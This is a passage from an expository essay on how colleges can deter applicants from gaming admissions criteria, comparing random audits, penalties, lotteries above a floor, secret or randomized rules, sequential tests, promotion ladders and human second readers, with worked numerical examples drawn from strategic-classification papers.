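If G is 10 and F is 40, an applicant loses on average by cheating once the chance of detection exceeds 20%. At 10% she gains 5 on average, and at 30% she loses 5. If a check exposes only half the cheats, the college has to check more than 40% of applicants to push the chance of detection above 20%.

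Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020) show in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* that when places are limited, a college can deter lying by checking a large enough share of the people it is about to admit, rather than a share of everyone who applies. If the penalty for being caught is worth four times the place, that share is a fifth. A college that admits 2,000 of 50,000 applicants would check 400 of the 2,000. If each check were a 15-minute conversation about the essay, the checks would take 100 hours, while interviewing every applicant would take 12,500.

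Estornell and colleagues also consider an institution that accepts everyone above a fixed score. It should use the same checking rate for everyone who could have gained by lying, because liars would otherwise choose the claims it checks least. If it checks nobody and its rule has no random element, it can remove the incentive to lie only by ignoring everything people report about themselves.

In admissions, F can be small. A college usually punishes cheating by rejecting the applicant or withdrawing the offer. An applicant who had no chance of getting in honestly loses nothing by that, so her F is 0, and under the formula the college would have to catch every cheat like her. Random checks therefore deter strong applicants, who have a real chance of admission to lose, more easily than weak ones, whose gaming does more damage to the class. A penalty that many colleges enforced together would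 deter weak applicants too, but it would make a false accusation much more serious.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, study how a college should choose its scoring rule and its checks together. A college that never checks can sometimes deal with easy faking by raising its standard, as when it asked for 150 books to find the homes that had 100. But it can't ask for a 6 on an essay scale that stops at 5. Checks are most useful when faking is easy and the standard can't go any higher, because they let the college keep using an item that it would otherwise have to give less weight to.

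In their example, meeting the standard honestly lowers a person's payoff by 0.6, and faking a figure lowers it by 0.2. Anyone caught faking ends up 2 worse off than someone accepted. If the chance of detection is 5%, faking lowers her expected payoff by 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so she fakes. If it is 40%, faking lowers her expected payoff by 1.0, so she takes the honest route. At 20%, faking and honesty leave her equally well off. If the honest route lowered her payoff by more than acceptance was worth, she would give up instead of improving.

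Checking more people than it takes to deter gaming does harm, because checks sometimes fail honest people. Suppose all 2,000 people about to get a place are honest, and a check wrongly fails 5% of honest people. Checking a fifth of them leads to 20 false accusations, while checking all of them leads to 100 and deters nobody else. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that, if deterrence is worth having, accuracy is highest at the lowest checking rate that deters gaming.

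A college could save money on checks by making the penalty harsher. With G at 10, raising the penalty F from 40 to 990 lowers the necessary detection rate from 20% to 1%. An institution that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer severe penalties and few checks. If that harm grows faster than the penalty, as Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume, applicants and the college together do better with a moderate penalty and more checks.

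Some cheating will continue even under the best policy, because deterring the people with least to lose may take more checking than it is worth. Other applicants will switch methods. An applicant who could either invent activities or hire a ghostwriter will stop cheating only when the college checks for both. The college should also announce how often it checks, since applicants respond to how often they expect to be checked. Both papers on checks rely on proofs, and Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's also uses simulations, so neither shows how real applicants would respond.

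### Secrecy and randomness in the rule

Applicants can't tailor their behavior to a scoring rule they don't know. Björkegren and colleagues estimate from the Kenyan experiment that replacing secret rules with published ones would reduce performance by less than 8% in that setting, if the evaluator had designed the rules with gaming in mind.

Institutions that hide their rules usually also refit them from time to time. In one of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, refitting on all past data took about a thousand rounds, or a thousand years of admissions, to get close to the rule that accounted for gaming from the start. A secret rule may also appear to work for years and then fail suddenly once people learn it.

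Secrecy is also unfair to applicants who have nobody to help them guess what counts, such as those who withheld useful test scores from Dartmouth. A reasonable compromise is to publish what counts and how much, but keep the questions secret, as examiners do. The contractors in Texarkana could teach the answers only because they knew the questions.

A college could also publish its rule but leave part of it to chance, for instance by drawing the weight on the essay at random after the deadline. Ball proves that when a score is a weighted sum, random weights do no better than the best fixed ones. Björkegren and colleagues object that randomness defeats a main purpose of openness, letting people know how an institution will judge them. But for yes-or-no decisions, Braverman and Garg argue that randomness can improve accuracy and reduce what people spend on gaming, according to *Improving Information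 from Manipulable Data*.

### Lotteries above a floor

With a strict cutoff, a single point can decide whether an applicant gets a place. A college can make that point worth less by setting a lower minimum score and drawing lots among everyone who reaches it. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 1,000 applicants and 300 places, everyone can buy up to 20 points, each costing 5% of what a place is worth. Nobody will spend more than her chance of a place justifies.

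| Rule | People who qualify | Chance of a place | Points bought in total | Average quality of the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 90, no lottery | 300 | 100% | 2,000 | 85 |
| Lottery above 75 | 400 | 75% | 1,125 | 80 |
| Lottery above 50 | 600 | 50% | 500 | 70 |

The lottery among applicants who score above 50 cuts spending on points by three-quarters, but it admits a much weaker class. The remaining gaming moves to the cutoff, where applicants with a quality between 40 and 50 buy points to qualify.

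The example overstates the loss for a real college, because the example's scores would rank applicants perfectly if nobody gamed them. The experiment with resampled applications suggested that a real ranking may already be partly luck. A college would lose little by holding a lottery among applicants whom the score can't reliably separate. But the lottery would have to replace holistic review for those applicants, which would probably reduce racial diversity. Applicants could also respond by sending out even more applications to enter more lotteries.

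Random acceptance is a poor substitute for checking applicants when places are not scarce. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti model this case and show that a random rule deters faking only if it keeps the chance of acceptance very low. If faking costs 30% of what acceptance is worth, the rule can accept qualified people at most 30% of the time, so it loses at least 70% of the gain from a perfect check. A selective college has to turn away many qualified people anyway, so it would lose less by using such a rule.

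### Tests taken in sequence

If a college tests two requirements one after the other, applicants can prepare for one at a time. *Testing under Strategic Manipulation* (Qiu and Shan, 2026) gives the example of European banks that had to report one safety ratio every month and another every quarter. Some cut their liquid assets just before the quarter ended to improve the quarterly ratio, then rebuilt them afterwards.

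Suppose a college tests mathematics and writing, and preparation makes applicants look better on test day without improving their ability. The college wants to admit as many qualified applicants as it can without admitting any unqualified ones. Qiu and Shan prove that it should announce a fixed order for the tests and set the passing standards above its true standards. With the same tests, a random order lets fewer people through, but many of those it stops are qualified applicants who need to prepare to meet the raised standards. Adding a third test doesn't help, since it only increases the burden on people who prepare for one test at a time.

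The college can do better still by offering a choice of procedures. Qiu and Shan construct two that no unqualified applicant would find worth passing, and every qualified applicant can pass at least one of them. A chatbot could ask each applicant a few questions and assign her to one of the two. The college doesn't have to trust her answers, because an unqualified applicant gains nothing by lying to get into either procedure.

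The advice reverses when preparation makes applicants better. The college should then keep its true standards, give its two tests in a random order, and keep that order secret. An applicant who doesn't know which test comes first has to be ready for both on the first day. Under a mild condition on the two requirements, everyone who gets in will have learned what both tests require.

Qiu and Shan assume that all applicants face the same cost of preparation and that the college knows it. When only some applicants can afford a tutor, a test strict enough to stop tutored applicants also stops good applicants who have no tutor, as the cutoff of 90 did in the half-coached example. No experiment has yet tested the model's advice on real applicants. A college that doesn't know whether preparation is gaming or improvement also can't tell which half of the advice to follow.

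### Rules that reward improvement over time

An applicant who takes a test only once will fake whenever faking takes less effort than learning. Repeated tests favour learning, because she keeps most of what she learns but has to fake again each time. *Stateful Strategic Regression* (Harris, Heidari and Wu) models effort that builds up in this way. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) adds forgetting and impatience, and arranges the tests in levels. People who do well move up a level, people who do badly move down, and higher levels bring larger rewards.

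Let c⁺ be the cost of gaining a point by learning and c⁻ the cost of gaining it by faking. A share γ of a person's skill survives from one test to the next, and β measures how much she values the next reward relative to this one. The long-run cost of a point gained by learning is then

(1 − βγ)c⁺

If this exceeds c⁻, no ladder can get her to learn. When β and γ are both 0.8, learning can be the better choice for her if it takes less than about 2.8 times as much effort as faking.

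The steps also have to be the right height. Huang and colleagues assume that each promotion brings better teaching or contacts, which raise a person's skill without any effort. If the steps are too low, people fake their way up and rely on these advantages to raise their skill. If the steps are too high, people fake or give up. When the rewards are large enough and faking isn't too easy, a ladder with well-chosen steps can bring people to any level through honest effort rather than faking.

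Huang and colleagues simulated such ladders with starting points taken from American credit scores. When learning was easy and faking was hard, the best ladder had six levels and nobody gamed it. When learning was hard and faking was easy, no ladder worked well, and the best one was worth about 83% less to the designer. A designer who overestimated how much skill people retain by just 10% lost 82% of the ladder's value, and everyone ended up gaming it. Underestimating retention by 30% lost almost none of the value, so it is safer to assume that people forget quickly and are impatient.

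Most colleges judge an applicant once, so they would have to create the later stages, perhaps by renewing scholarships each year based on supervised exams. Students could respond by taking easier courses, which is the reversed incentive described earlier. With a ladder, students from weak schools could also lose their scholarships just as they were catching up.

### Human second readers and varied models

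An applicant finds it harder to rehearse against several readers than against one. In the earlier example, picking the best of 100 drafts with the college's own model gained her 2.5 points. If the college averages that model's score with one from a person who has unrelated quirks, she gains about 1.25. If it averages five models instead, and she can rehearse against all of them, she gains 1.1 when their quirks are unrelated but 1.9 when the quirks have a correlation of 0.5. So adding one person can protect a college better than adding four models that resemble the first. Similarity between models also limits how much a vote among them can reduce self-preference.

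But human readers are expensive, and they may suspect honest essays, as the officers at the policy programme did. A cheaper design sends a random sample of essays to an extra reader. The sample includes some essays on which the model and the first reader agree, which a rule like Virginia Tech's never sends for another reading. A thousand extra readings at two minutes each would take about 33 hours.

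Applicants will respond by writing essays with the qualities that both people and models rate highly, and a good enough ghostwriter will do the same. Extra readers can't tell who wrote a convincing essay.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Gaming it stops | Gaming it leaves | Tested outside theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower weight, fixed in advance | Inflating a score that people differ in their ability to inflate | Inflating whatever gains weight | Yes, in Kenya, with small stakes |
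| Supervised work | Help from chatbots, editors and ghostwriters | Coaching for the supervised task | Partly, in placement test records |
| Random checks | Lies that a check can expose | Permitted help, and lies by people with little to lose | Not by the papers discussed, which use proofs and simulations |
| Secret rule | Aiming at the rule, until it leaks | Gaming by families with good advice | Partly, since the Kenyan study measured the cost of disclosure |
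| Random weights | Little, when the score is a weighted sum | Most kinds | No |
| Lottery above a floor | Paying heavily to pass a strict cutoff | Gaming to reach the floor | Not for its effect on gaming |
| Strict tests in a known order | Dressing up for one test at a time | Gaming by people who can do it more cheaply than the college assumed | No |
| Promotion and relegation | Faking that people would have to keep repeating | Faking that is very cheap | Only in simulations that start from real credit scores |
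| Human second reader | Wording tuned to a model | Convincing work by somebody else | In use, but without published figures on gaming |
| Varied models | Wording tuned to one model's quirks | Wording that suits a taste the models share | Partly, in experiments on resumes |

Some of these remedies reduce how much a college must rely on others. In the audit example, a lottery that gave qualified applicants a 50% chance would cut the gain from cheating from 10 to 5. If the penalty stayed at 40, the college would need a detection rate of about 11% instead of 20%. Giving the essay less weight would also lower the detection rate needed.

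Secrecy tends to make low weights less effective. A low weight reduces gaming only if applicants believe it is low, and a college that hides its weights gives them no reason to. An applicant who has heard that essays decide everything will keep hiring an editor, even if the college has given essays little weight for two years.
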